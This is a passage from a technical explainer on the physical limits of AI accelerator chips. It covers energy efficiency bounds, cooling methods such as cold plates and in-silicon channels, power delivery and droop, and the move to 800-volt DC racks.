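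The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation was about a factor of 5 in either direction. They summarise the remaining room for improvement as a factor of 50 to 1,000.

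At 40 percent a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years, or until 2038 counting from the H100's launch. A 50-fold gain would take until 2034 and a 1,000-fold gain until 2043. The 200-fold gain would take 21 years at the 29 percent a year implied by Epoch AI's longer doubling time, and 47 years at the 12 percent a year from the H100 to Rubin at 16 bits.

Rubin has already achieved some of the possible efficiency gains. The central estimate is still about 130 to 170 times Rubin's efficiency at 16 bits, depending on which power rating is right, and about 240 to 310 times at 4 bits. The gap is larger at 4 bits because Rubin's speed rises less than 16-fold when it goes from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

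Several of the inputs are optimistic. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold drop in wire capacitance, but they report that it did not improve from 2007 to 2022, and the industry roadmap projects no improvement for another 15 years. They also count mainly the wires within an arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules today, as much energy as 23,000 4-bit operations would use at the efficiency limit they estimate.

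### How low the voltage can go

Supply voltage strongly affects the result because wire energy grows with the square of the voltage. The logarithmic midpoint of the assumed range is 0.24 volts, about a third of what chips use now.

In theory, a circuit can distinguish 0 from 1 at 36 millivolts, or 2 ln 2 times the thermal voltage. But even a perfect transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so at 36 millivolts its on-current would be only four times its off-current. Ho and colleagues reject such a low voltage as unrealistic because correcting the errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved.

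In studies of multipliers and other circuits, energy per operation was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Below that voltage, the extra leakage outweighs the saving in switching energy. Another analysis puts the practical minimum supply voltage at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 volts keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 volts drives enough current.

The model omits leakage. Ho and colleagues found leakage negligible if the supply voltage stays high enough, but their range extends down to 0.1 volts, where that condition is doubtful. With every other input at its midpoint, a supply of 0.5 volts would reduce the 207-fold gain to about 80-fold, and 0.6 volts to about 60-fold. Both are within the published range of 50 to 1,000.

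Lowering a chip's supply voltage reduces its switching energy but also slows it down. Dally reports that a small 4-bit NVIDIA test accelerator, made in a 5-nanometre process, runs at 1,760 megahertz with a 1.05-volt supply but at only 152 megahertz, almost 12 times slower, with 0.46 volts. The lower voltage should cut switching energy about fivefold, and at 0.46 volts the chip reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule when half of its inputs were zeros.

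To match Rubin's 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, NVIDIA would need about 1,500 square millimetres of this circuit at the higher voltage. At the lower voltage, it would need about 17,000 square millimetres, the area of 21 of its largest dies.

Few buyers would accept that trade at present prices. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years at full power. Cutting switching energy by four fifths would save at most $2,400 per chip, much less than the price of the extra silicon. The saving is worth more to a company that makes its own chips at cost, or to one whose site cannot get more electricity. For other buyers, efficiency gains that depend on very low voltages may stop well short of the physical limit.

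### Beyond today's technology

The estimate by Ho and colleagues applies only to digital chips that work much like today's. It leaves out optical links, carbon nanotubes, analogue circuits and in-memory computing.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group presents as a rough note, estimates the limits of chip efficiency. For current technology, it adopts the 200-fold figure from Ho and colleagues, so it doesn't independently support that number. For technology close to Landauer's limit, it assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits: 8 because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, plus a few in intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times the 10¹³ that Forethought takes as today's level. Rubin's 8-bit efficiency is close to 10¹³ operations per joule.

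At 40 percent a year, a 3-million-fold gain would take 44 years. Real devices are unlikely to reach this upper bound, because it includes no energy for wires and no margin for thermal errors. Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times Landauer's limit for reliability, which would reduce the gain to between 30,000-fold and 300,000-fold.

Reversible computing could in principle go further. Landauer's principle applies only when a computer erases information, and a reversible circuit keeps enough information to work out its inputs from its outputs. It also recovers most of the charge on its wires instead of draining it to ground. To do this, it has to charge the wires gradually, and doubling the charging time roughly halves the energy lost. Ho and colleagues say that reversible computing would require substantial redesign, because signals that take different times to arrive would disrupt the process.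 A reversible chip would also run more slowly, so, like a chip at very low voltage, it would need more silicon to do the same work in the same time.

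## Removing heat from the chip

As long as faster accelerators need more power, they give off more heat, which has to reach the outside air without the transistors overheating. Hot transistors leak more current, and high temperatures wear out a chip's wiring sooner. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) gives 105°C as the temperature at which NVIDIA's chips have to slow their clocks.

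### From the transistor to the outside air

Heat flows only from a hotter place to a cooler one, so every layer between the transistors and the coolant must be hotter on one side than on the other. The temperature difference across a layer is

$$\Delta T = q\,R$$

where *q* is the heat flux in watts per square centimetre and *R* is the thermal resistance of one square centimetre of the layer. For a solid layer, *R* is the thickness divided by the thermal conductivity. Heat crosses the layers one after another, so their resistances add up.

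The table gives an example at 100 watts per square centimetre. The package has a copper lid, and soft thermal interface materials fill the gaps between solid parts. The conductivities of the two interface materials match products described in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). The thicknesses and the resistance of the last step are assumptions.

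| Step | Resistance (°C per W/cm²) | Temperature rise (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon, 0.7 mm | 0.06 | 6 |
| Good interface material, 0.05 mm | 0.05 | 5 |
| Copper lid, 2 mm | 0.05 | 5 |
| Ordinary interface material, 0.05 mm | 0.13 | 13 |
| Cold plate to coolant | 0.10 | 10 |
| Total | 0.39 | 39 |

The two interface layers cause nearly half of the temperature rise, although each is thinner than a sheet of paper. With coolant at 45°C, the transistors in this example would be at 84°C.

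The coolant carries heat from the chip to a heat exchanger, which passes it to the building's water loop. Outdoor coils or cooling towers then release the heat to the air. Each transfer requires a temperature difference of a few degrees, so the outside air must be cooler than the coolant returning to the chip, unless the system uses refrigeration.

### AI chips compared with the Pentium 4

The next table compares NVIDIA's leading accelerators with Prescott, the Pentium 4 on which Intel's clock speeds stalled. Intel published the figures for Prescott, and NVIDIA published those for the V100. The power ratings of the next three chips come from Smith, and their die areas come from Tirumala and Wong. Tom's Hardware reported two power ratings for Rubin, and the table includes both. Rubin's area is an upper limit that assumes two dies of the largest printable size, 26 by 33 millimetres.

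| Chip | Power (W) | Die area (mm²) | Average heat flux (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescott (2004) | 115 | 112 | 103 |
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 815 | 37 |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 826 | 48 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 814 | 86 |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 | over 1,600 | under 63 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 | up to 1,716 | at least 105 |
| Rubin (2026), unofficial rating | 2,300 | up to 1,716 | at least 134 |

Every accelerator before Rubin had a lower average heat flux than Prescott. Rubin draws 16 to 20 times as much power as Prescott but has about 15 times the area, so most of the increase in power comes from the extra silicon.

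Unlike Prescott's, the accelerators' power ratings also include memory. *Space-CIM* (Mugdho, Hasan and Wang, 2026) models the A100's memory as using 80 of the 400 watts. If memory takes the same share of Rubin's power, Rubin's processor dies run at roughly 84 to 107 watts per square centimetre, about the same as Prescott.

Clock speeds therefore stalled at a heat flux that could be removed, but not practically in a desktop computer with a fan.

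Rubin has less thermal margin than this comparison suggests. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that its transistors run at 85 to 90°C at 1,800 watts with 45°C coolant, which is 40 to 45°C above the coolant temperature. That difference is proportional to power, so at 2,300 watts it would be 51 to 57°C. The transistors would then reach 96 to 102°C, just below the temperature at which the chip has to slow down.

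### Hot spots

Heat flux varies widely across the die because the arithmetic units are much busier than the rest of the chip. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (Zhou, Zhou and Yue, 2026) reports that local heat fluxes have passed 1,000 watts per square centimetre. That is almost ten times Rubin's average.

A chip can survive intense hot spots because heat from a small spot spreads sideways through the silicon. In thick silicon, the centre of a round hot spot is hotter than its surroundings by about *qa*/*k*, where *q* is the spot's power density, *a* is its radius and *k* is the conductivity of silicon, about 1.2 watts per centimetre per °C. At 1,000 watts per square centimetre, a spot a tenth of a millimetre across is only about 4°C hotter than the silicon around it. A spot one millimetre across is about 40°C hotter, which would take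 up nearly all of Rubin's temperature budget. Designers can therefore tolerate intense hot spots if they keep them small and far apart.

Heat spreads less well in thin silicon. Chips powered through the back, as in Intel's 18A process, need silicon no more than about 300 nanometres thick behind the transistors. The research centre imec put the resulting thermal penalty at 10 to 30 percent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks*.

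Engineers can also direct more coolant to the hot spots. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (Liu, 2026) describes software that repeatedly simulates the temperatures of NVIDIA's GB200 module and redraws the coolant channels to favour its hottest regions.

### Air and cold plates

In air cooling, a metal heat sink spreads the heat over many thin fins, and fans blow air between them. A large heat sink can cool a small, intense heat source like Prescott. Total power limits air cooling, because air carries so little heat for its volume. Removing 1,000 watts with coolant that warms by 10°C takes about 5,000 litres of air a minute, but only 1.4 litres of water.

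Sam Naffziger of AMD told a 2025 packaging conference that high-speed fans could cool devices of up to 1,000 watts but then used about 20 percent of a server rack's power, Semiconductor Engineering reported. The pumps in liquid cooling systems use far less power.

A cold plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through internal channels, replaces the heat sink. It still sits on top of the package, so heat must cross the interface material to reach it. The chip manufacturer TSMC tested the effect of this layer using 40°C water and a package with heaters in place of working processors. At one to two litres a minute, the package could dissipate 1,900 to 2,300 watts with a lid and 2,500 to 3,000 watts without one. Raising the flow above four litres a minute brought little further gain in either case, because the interface material had become the main limit on heat transfer.

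Removing the lid and one interface layer would cut the total resistance in the earlier example by 46 percent, which would allow 85 percent more power. TSMC gained only about 30 percent. Its materials probably differed from those in the example, and a lid also helps by spreading heat sideways.

Rubin's reported power draw of 1,800 to 2,300 watts is close to what TSMC's lidded package could handle. The two packages are not identical, but the comparison suggests that NVIDIA cannot raise power much further with an ordinary lid, cold plate and warm water.

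### Boiling the coolant

Two-phase cooling lets the liquid boil. Turning a gram of water into steam takes about 54 times as much heat as warming it by 10°C, so a small flow can carry a lot of heat. The liquid also stays near its boiling point, which evens out the temperature across the chip. However, vapour can cover part of the surface and keep liquid away from it, and that part then heats up very quickly.

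A vapour chamber is a sealed, flat box that spreads heat using a little liquid inside. The liquid evaporates above the chip, condenses in cooler parts of the box and returns through a porous lining. Gaalema and colleagues cite vapour chambers that handled more than 700 watts per square centimetre. The box only moves heat to a larger surface, so something else has to cool that surface.

Water boils at 100°C at normal pressure, only 5°C below the 105°C limit. In *Two-phase Liquid Cooling of Vertically Stacked High-Power Chips*, Feng, Tang and colleagues ran water directly through two stacked test chips of one square centimetre each. Boiling began in the lower chip, and the temperature there fluctuated by no more than 3.2°C. But the average temperature at the measuring point was between 102 and 126°C, and most of that range is above the limit. A practical system would need a lower pressure or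 a liquid that boils at a lower temperature.

### Channels in the silicon

When coolant touches the silicon, heat does not have to pass through a lid or interface material. David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease of Stanford University demonstrated this in 1981 by running water through narrow channels etched into the back of a silicon chip. The water removed 790 watts per square centimetre, and the chip became 71°C hotter than the incoming water. The total thermal resistance was therefore 0.09°C for each watt per square centimetre, less than a quarter of that in the earlier example.

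Narrow channels cool well because heat travels only a short way from the wall into the liquid. In smooth flow, halving a channel's width doubles the heat that each square centimetre of wall transfers to the liquid for the same temperature difference. It also makes room for more channels, which adds wall area. But at the same flow speed, halving the width quadruples the pressure needed per centimetre of channel, and narrow channels clog more easily.

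Feng and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff in their stacked chips, which had rows of tiny pins instead of channels. Raising the flow about fivefold improved heat transfer by a factor of 2.9 to 5.0 but increased the pressure drop 18-fold. Even so, removing 262 watts of heat took only about 0.7 watts of pumping power, not counting losses in the pump.

Microsoft has brought the method closest to ordinary use. In 2025 it announced lab tests in which etched channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a graphics processor by 65 percent, according to Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter*. The channels, about as wide as a human hair, have to be deep enough to avoid clogging but shallow enough not to weaken the silicon. With the Swiss company Corintis, Microsoft also tried channels that branch like the veins of a leaf to bring more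 coolant to hot spots.

In 2026 the company reported on a working NVIDIA GH200, a module whose accelerator is from the same generation as the H100. According to Ahmad and colleagues, straight channels lowered the thermal resistance between the processor and the incoming coolant by 51 to 60 percent at a coolant flow of one litre a minute. If NVIDIA could halve Rubin's resistance in the same way, the chip could give off twice as much heat at the same temperature.

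Microsoft recorded nine possible clogging events in about 4,370 observations over six months and found no measurable erosion of the silicon. The module ran benchmarks for three weeks, then a continuous load for another week. Microsoft was still testing how often whole clusters would fail. That rate matters more to an operator with thousands of chips, each with its own seals and channels.

TSMC instead formed small pillars on the back of the silicon and let water flow between them. Its test package dissipated 4,000 watts with water flowing at four litres a minute and 5,300 watts at eight, again with water at 40°C. TSMC developed new sealants because the package had to stay sealed while it warped and expanded with heat. The package passed tests for leaks and moisture.

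### Why NVIDIA lets its coolant run warm

NVIDIA's Rubin systems accept coolant at up to 45°C, which leaves the chips at about 55°C, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026). Colder coolant would make the chips cooler, but in most climates the outside air can cool a liquid to 45°C for most or all of the year. An operator then needs only outdoor coils and fans. Cooling the liquid to 20°C in summer would take chillers, which use a lot of electricity, or cooling towers, which evaporate water.

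NVIDIA says cooling has historically taken up to 40 percent of a data centre's electricity. It estimates that liquid cooling can save a 50-megawatt site more than $4 million a year in energy and water. With dry outdoor coils, water use falls from about 10 million litres per megawatt per year to almost none. These are the seller's own figures, and they depend on the climate, because a site in Phoenix would need chillers on more days than one in Scotland.

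Warmer coolant makes the chip itself use more energy, because offsetting the extra leakage takes higher threshold and supply voltages. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolate from Rubin's published operating conditions to estimate that raising the coolant from 45 to 60°C would increase the energy for each token, or piece of text, by 29 percent. Once outside air can do nearly all the cooling, raising the coolant temperature further saves little, so 45°C looks like a sensible compromise.

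The flow this takes is easy to calculate. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,186 joules, so a litre a minute that warms by 10°C carries

$$\frac{1\ \text{kg} \times 4186\ \text{J/(kg}\cdot{}^{\circ}\text{C)} \times 10\,{}^{\circ}\text{C}}{60\ \text{s}} \approx 700\ \text{W}$$

A Rubin GPU at 1,800 watts needs about 2.6 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10°C, and a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 170. NVIDIA's coolant is one quarter propylene glycol, which holds slightly less heat than water, so it needs a slightly higher flow. Operators could halve the flow by letting the coolant warm by 20°C, but the chips at the end of its path would run hotter.

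### Stacked chips

Stacking chips shortens the wires between them, but it also sends more heat through the same area. If a cold plate on top cools *N* identical layers, the top surface has to pass *N* times the heat flux of one layer. Heat from the lower layers also has to cross the upper ones. If *r* is the resistance between neighbouring layers, the bottom layer is hotter than the top one by

$$\Delta T = r\,q\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

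With two layers, the difference is *rq*. With five it is 10*rq*, because the heat from the bottom layer crosses four boundaries, the heat from the next layer crosses three, and so on.

Imec simulated a stack of five chips that gave off 100 watts each. The hottest transistors reached well over 500°C with air cooling, about 250°C with a cold plate, and only 48°C with coolant flowing between the layers. The stack built by Feng and colleagues is a small step in this direction, with two layers at 126 and 140 watts. But coolant between layers pushes the chips further apart, and the electrical connections have to pass through the silicon pins or walls that separate the channels.

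Memory makes stacking even harder. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is itself a stack of memory chips and normally sits beside the processor. The charge that holds each bit leaks faster at higher temperatures, so a hot memory chip spends more of its time restoring its contents. Mugdho and colleagues use safe limits of 95°C for the processor and 85°C for HBM, and cite a drop in the memory's effective bandwidth to about 73 percent at 85°C.

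Even beside the processor, HBM can become the limiting part. Microsoft's channels lowered the thermal resistance of the GH200's memory by only 27 to 37 percent, because a cold plate still cooled the memory through interface material. Samsung found that bonding the layers of a memory stack directly, copper to copper, lowered the stack's total thermal resistance by 7.7 percent with liquid cooling, and estimated that this would allow about 4 percent more power for the whole package. Samsung considers today's approach adequate for stacks of 16 layers but expects stacks of 20 or 24 layers to need a new one.

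Placing HBM on top of the processor would make the data path much shorter, but the processor's heat would then have to pass through the memory. In imec's simulation, the processor peaked at 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C under the same cooling when the memory sat beside it, as is usual, according to TechRadar's *HBM on GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*. Imec (2025) reported that a combination of changes brought the peak down to 70.8°C, including cooling the package from both sides and halving the processor's clock speed, which slowed AI training. Imec still expected the stacked design to deliver more computing from the same package area than the side-by-side one.

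The best evidence from a working product comes from the Kirin 2026, a phone chip that splits its busiest blocks over two layers of silicon. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) reports that the lower layer runs only a few degrees warmer than the upper one. At the same speed as in the previous, flat chip, the neural-network block used 66 percent less power, and its power density fell by 73 percent.

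Shorter wires account for only part of that saving. The new block has four large cores where the old one had one large and two small, so each could run slower, at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. Switching energy scales with the square of voltage, so the lower voltage alone reduces it by 58 percent. A larger flat chip could have saved energy the same way. Another block, for signal processing, used 25 percent less power, but its power density rose by 24 percent because its footprint had shrunk by 40 percent. At full speed, the power density of the main blocks also rose above that of the flat chip. Data-centre accelerators run near full speed most of the time, so Huawei's result transfers poorly to them.

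### How near the thermal limit is

Gaalema and colleagues estimate that at 1,800 watts Rubin, a 3-nanometre chip, runs only 15 to 20°C below the temperature at which it has to slow down. Some researchers and engineers think that heat already limits AI chips or soon will. Chen, Cong and colleagues write in *AI+HW 2035* (2026) that power and thermal limits "now directly cap AI performance". A Microsoft manager said in 2025 that in as soon as five years, anyone still relying heavily on cold plates would be "stuck".

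The cooling method determines whether they are right. The table lists the heat fluxes that engineers have reached or proposed. TSMC's figures are rough because they assume that the heaters covered about 1,400 square millimetres, half the area of the interposer (the base that joins the dies). The interposer's area is 3.3 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

| Method | Heat flux (W/cm²) | Status |
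|---|---|---|
| Cold plate on a lidded package, TSMC | 135–160 | Built, with heaters |
| Cold plate without a lid, TSMC | 180–210 | Built, with heaters |
| Pins in the silicon, Georgia Tech | over 300 | Built, as a test device |
| Pillars on the silicon, TSMC | about 375 | Built, with heaters |
| Channels fed by small jets | 3,000 | Built, in a laboratory |
| Boiling jets on etched silicon, ZettaLith | 321 | Neither built nor simulated |

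ZettaLith is a proposed AI computer the size of a silicon wafer. Silverbrook (2025) states in *ZettaLith* that the computer's performance figures are theoretical upper bounds, but others have used different methods to demonstrate cooling in the range it requires. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment that set the record for heat removal, 3,000 watts per square centimetre, while using only about 0.9 watts per square centimetre for pumping. They list pressure, clogging and the difficulty of building channels into a package as the main barriers to large-scale use.

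The claim of a nearby limit is therefore reasonable for warm-water cold plates on lidded packages, since Rubin comes close to that limit, but it is too strong for chips in general. TSMC's pillars removed roughly three times Rubin's heat flux, and Microsoft has run a real accelerator with coolant in its silicon for months. The remaining obstacles are mostly manufacturing, reliability and cost.

Average heat flux rose 5 to 12 percent a year from the H100 to Rubin. At 12 percent, cooling as good as TSMC's pillars would be sufficient for about nine more years. Stacking processors would reach that cooling's limit much sooner, because three layers at Rubin's heat flux would send 315 to 400 watts through each square centimetre of the top surface.

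## Delivering power to the chip and the rack

A low supply voltage makes it difficult to deliver power to a chip because it increases the current the chip needs, which is its power divided by its voltage. At 0.8 volts, a 1,000-watt chip needs 1,250 amperes.

Current heats every conductor it flows through. If the path to the chip has resistance *R*, it wastes

$$P_{\text{loss}} = I^2 R = \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R$$

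Doubling the chip's power therefore quadruples the loss, and so does halving its voltage.

The table shows the power loss in a path of 10 microohms (millionths of an ohm). It assumes 0.8 volts for the accelerators, the top of the 0.6 to 0.8 volt range that *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) gives for today's processors.

| Chip | Power (W) | Voltage (V) | Current (A) | Loss (W) | Share of chip power |
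|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 (2003) | 75 | 1.4 | 54 | 0.03 | 0.04% |
| 1,000-watt accelerator | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1,250 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 | 0.8 | 2,250 | 51 | 2.8% |
| Rubin (2026), unofficial rating | 2,300 | 0.8 | 2,875 | 83 | 3.6% |

At 0.6 volts, the last figure would be 147 watts. But these currents are somewhat too high, because memory has its own supply. If memory takes a fifth of the power, a 2,300-watt Rubin needs 2,300 amperes at 0.8 volts and loses 53 watts. That current is still higher than the 2,000 amperes that Zahner and colleagues cite as a projection for 2028.

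### Voltage droop

An accelerator can go from idle to full load almost at once, and its current can rise by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more. Every conductor has some inductance, which resists changes in current. The resulting voltage drop equals the inductance times the rate of change, so at 2,000 amperes per microsecond even 10 picohenries (trillionths of a henry) causes a drop of 20 millivolts. A single small ceramic capacitor has at least 120 picohenries, or 30 in special low-inductance designs, which is one reason boards carry so many in parallel.

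This dip in the chip's voltage is called droop. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so if the droop is too deep, signals arrive after the clock tick that should have captured them.

The regulators that convert the supply to the chip's voltage typically switch about a million times a second, which is too slow to prevent droop. Until they respond, capacitors on the chip, the package and the board supply the missing charge. The capacitors nearest the transistors act fastest but store the least charge. The voltage can droop several times in a row as one set of capacitors takes over from another, and these droops can add up.

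Engineers usually allow the supply voltage to vary by 5 to 10 percent from its nominal value. At 0.8 volts, 5 percent is 40 millivolts. To keep the voltage within that limit when the current jumps by 2,000 amperes, the whole power delivery path must have an impedance (opposition to both steady and changing current) of at most 20 microohms at frequencies up to several hundred megahertz.

The allowance raises the chip's energy use all the time, because the supply voltage must always be high enough for the chip to work at the bottom of a droop. If its circuits need 0.76 volts to keep up with the clock, a 5 percent allowance means supplying 0.8 volts. Switching energy grows with the square of voltage, so each operation takes 11 percent more energy than it would with a steady supply. A 10 percent allowance adds 23 percent. In a 2,300-watt chip that uses nearly all its power for switching, the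 5 percent allowance accounts for about 220 watts, well over the 83 watts lost in the 10-microohm path.

### Regulators under the chip and inside the package

In most servers, the regulators sit beside the processor, and current reaches it across the circuit board. Vertical power delivery puts the regulators on the back of the board, directly under the processor. Zahner and colleagues cite designs that cut the resistance of the path by up to a factor of 19, and resistances as low as 5 to 7 microohms. A Rubin drawing 2,875 amperes would lose 50 watts in a path of 6 microohms, and more than 900 watts if the resistance were 19 times higher.

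Vertical delivery also reduces droop, mainly its slower part. In simulations by Zahner and colleagues, moving a regulator from 50 millimetres away to directly below the chip nearly halved the inductance of the loop between them. The supply's response to faster changes still depended on the capacitors and the position of the board's power layers.

The regulators are still too bulky. One proposed target is 1 ampere per square millimetre from a regulator less than 5 millimetres high. Zahner and colleagues list 22 designs from 2020 to 2025, and none meets it. The densest delivers 0.71 amperes per square millimetre and is 8.4 millimetres high. Even at the target density, supplying 2,875 amperes would take 2,875 square millimetres of regulators, far more than the area of Rubin's two dies.

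Voltage conversion also wastes more power than a short path does. One of the listed designs converts 48 volts to 1 volt and delivers up to 1,500 amperes. At full load it is 85.7 percent efficient, so it gives off about 250 watts of heat while supplying 1,500 watts. Regulators beside the processor also give off heat, but those underneath add it where cooling is hardest, because most cold plates cool only the top.

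Another approach is to bring power into the package at a higher voltage and do the last conversion there. At 3 volts, delivering 2,300 watts takes only 767 amperes, and a 10-microohm path would lose 6 watts instead of 83. The regulator on the board also no longer has to bring the voltage below 1 volt. A regulator on the die avoids the inductance of the board and package, so a jump in load causes one droop instead of several.

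In 2025, researchers demonstrated an on-chip regulator that converts 3 volts to 1 volt using capacitors built into the silicon. It delivered up to 5.7 amperes per square millimetre, with a peak efficiency of 90.6 percent. Regulators supplying 2,875 amperes at that density would occupy about 500 square millimetres of silicon and add more than 200 watts of heat inside the package. Designs that use separate capacitors or inductors in the package have stayed below about 0.4 amperes per square millimetre. According to Zahner and colleagues, makers of graphics processors still keep the regulator off the chip.

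### Power through the back of the silicon

Inside the chip, power ordinarily reaches the transistors through the same stack of metal layers that carries signals, and the lowest layers have very thin wires with high resistance. Backside power delivery moves the power wiring to the other side of the silicon, where the wires can be thicker and don't take space from signal wiring. Thicker wires lose less voltage, so the transistors can run faster at the same supply voltage, or at the same speed with a lower one.

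Intel's 18A process uses backside power delivery, but the 18 to 25 percent performance gain that Intel claims for the process also comes partly from the switch to gate-all-around transistors. In an accelerator already close to its temperature limit, the higher temperatures caused by thinner silicon could offset part of the gain.

### From 54 volts to 800 in the rack

Within a chip, the transistors determine the voltage, so engineers can only shorten the power's path or convert the power closer to the transistors. In a rack, they can also raise the voltage.

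Most AI racks distribute power at 48 to 54 volts of direct current (DC). A 600-kilowatt rack would need about 11,000 amperes at 54 volts but only 750 at 800 volts. A busbar, the thick metal bar that carries this current, with a resistance of 50 microohms would waste about 6,200 watts at 54 volts and 28 watts at 800. In practice, engineers mostly use the higher voltage to make the conductors smaller. *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, a SemiAnalysis report (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026), estimates that a 1-megawatt rack at about 50 volts needs 200 kilograms of copper busbars. It also calculates that the power supplies for a 600-kilowatt rack would fill about a whole rack, leaving no room for accelerators.

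Current racks have not reached that point. Bontigui and colleagues put Rubin racks at 180 to 220 kilowatts, which existing systems can still supply. NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack, at about 600 kilowatts, will need a new system.

Using 800 volts throughout a building also removes conversion stages. Today, power usually takes these steps:

1. A transformer lowers the grid's voltage to 415 or 480 volts of alternating current (AC).
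2. A backup system converts it to DC, the form batteries use, and back to AC.
3. Power supplies in the rack convert it to about 50 volts DC.
4. Regulators on the board lower it to less than 1 volt, usually by way of 12 volts.

In a site built for 800 volts, equipment at the entrance converts grid power to DC once, and batteries connect to the DC supply. This avoids the double conversion in the second step, which wastes 2 to 3 percent of the power. A converter near the chips still has to lower the 800 volts to about 50, although that step may also become unnecessary. Semiconductor Today's *Navitas collaborates with NVIDIA on 24kW, 800V-to-12V power delivery board* describes a board, shown in October 2026, that converts 800 volts directly to 12.

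Bontigui and colleagues expect the change to cut a facility's power use by about 5 percent, or more than 50 megawatts for a site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. Fifty megawatts would power another 20,000 Rubins at the 2,500 watts per accelerator of NVIDIA's example site. Patrizio (2026) gives a larger saving of 8 to 12 percent of annual energy costs in *Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers*.

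Patrizio also reports that DC needs 50 to 80 percent less copper than AC, while NVIDIA claims 45 percent less. Both reductions are much smaller than the 15-fold drop in current within the rack, probably because the baseline for 800 volts is the AC wiring that feeds racks today, which already runs at several hundred volts.

Higher voltage makes the equipment more dangerous to people and harder to protect. A 50-volt rack is in the extra-low-voltage class, where electrical isolation between circuits is optional. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *From Grid to Chip* that isolation becomes mandatory at 800 volts. Faults are also harder to interrupt. When a switch opens under load, current can keep flowing through the air as an arc. Alternating current drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps put the arc out, but direct current has no such zero crossings. Grounding and circuit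 protection therefore need more careful design, and the industry has no dedicated standard yet for computing equipment at 800 volts.

Google, Meta and Microsoft reduced part of the risk with a shared design that has one conductor at +400 volts and another at −400 volts. The conductors differ by 800 volts, but neither is more than 400 volts from ground. Manufacturers can therefore use parts already made in large numbers for electric cars. NVIDIA instead uses a single 800-volt conductor and a return conductor.

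### Where the 800-volt transition stands

The first systems convert power beside the computing racks. In November 2026, ServerNews' *Vertiv дополнила серию решений для электропитания 800 В DC* described a cabinet that takes in 480 volts AC and puts out either 800 or ±400 volts DC. It holds thirty 30-kilowatt power modules and enough battery capacity for at least 50 seconds. An operator can add such cabinets to an existing building, but the upstream equipment and its losses remain. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that this approach adds $400,000 to $500,000 per megawatt. They expected the first adopters, mainly Google and Meta, to start in late 2026 or early 2027, and whole buildings to use high-voltage DC from 2029.

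SemiAnalysis later became more pessimistic about NVIDIA's 800-volt design. *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp* (Chen, 2026) reports the firm's forecast that large-scale deployment could slip from 2027 to beyond 2028. A June news summary, *The organization stated that the landing time of 800VDC and CPO* (2026), gives the firm's explanation that large cloud companies had doubts about the design, while 400-volt equipment was still on schedule for late 2026. The Kyber rack may also be late. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) covers the reported delay and quotes NVIDIA's reply that its "roadmap is intact."

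华尔街见闻's *英伟达核心能源生态伙伴称：“800V正常推进中* reports that suppliers told a Chinese news site that 800-volt work was on track. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Delta, a main supplier, would make its first small deliveries to North American cloud companies in the last quarter of 2026. Slow adoption could still follow small deliveries in 2026 and factory production in early 2027, so the accounts are compatible. Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system* reports one installation at a large AI data centre in China.

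Cost, standards and the rack itself seem to have delayed the move to 800-volt DC power so far, although the physics favours it. In August 2026, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were working on an open 800-volt standard. NVIDIA had also published reference designs for moving sites from AC to mixed and then fully 800-volt power, according to *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories* (Tarre, 2026).

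### When thousands of chips start and stop together

Capacitors near the chip can buffer changes in load that last microseconds, but changes that last a second or more pass through to the building's supply and then to the grid.

Training a large model makes power draw rise and fall continually. Each accelerator works on its own share of the data, then all of them stop to combine their results before any can continue. A chip draws close to its maximum power while computing, but its power can fall almost to the idle level while it exchanges data. Because all the chips do this in step, the swings don't average out. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) adds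 that running trained models does not cause similar patterns.

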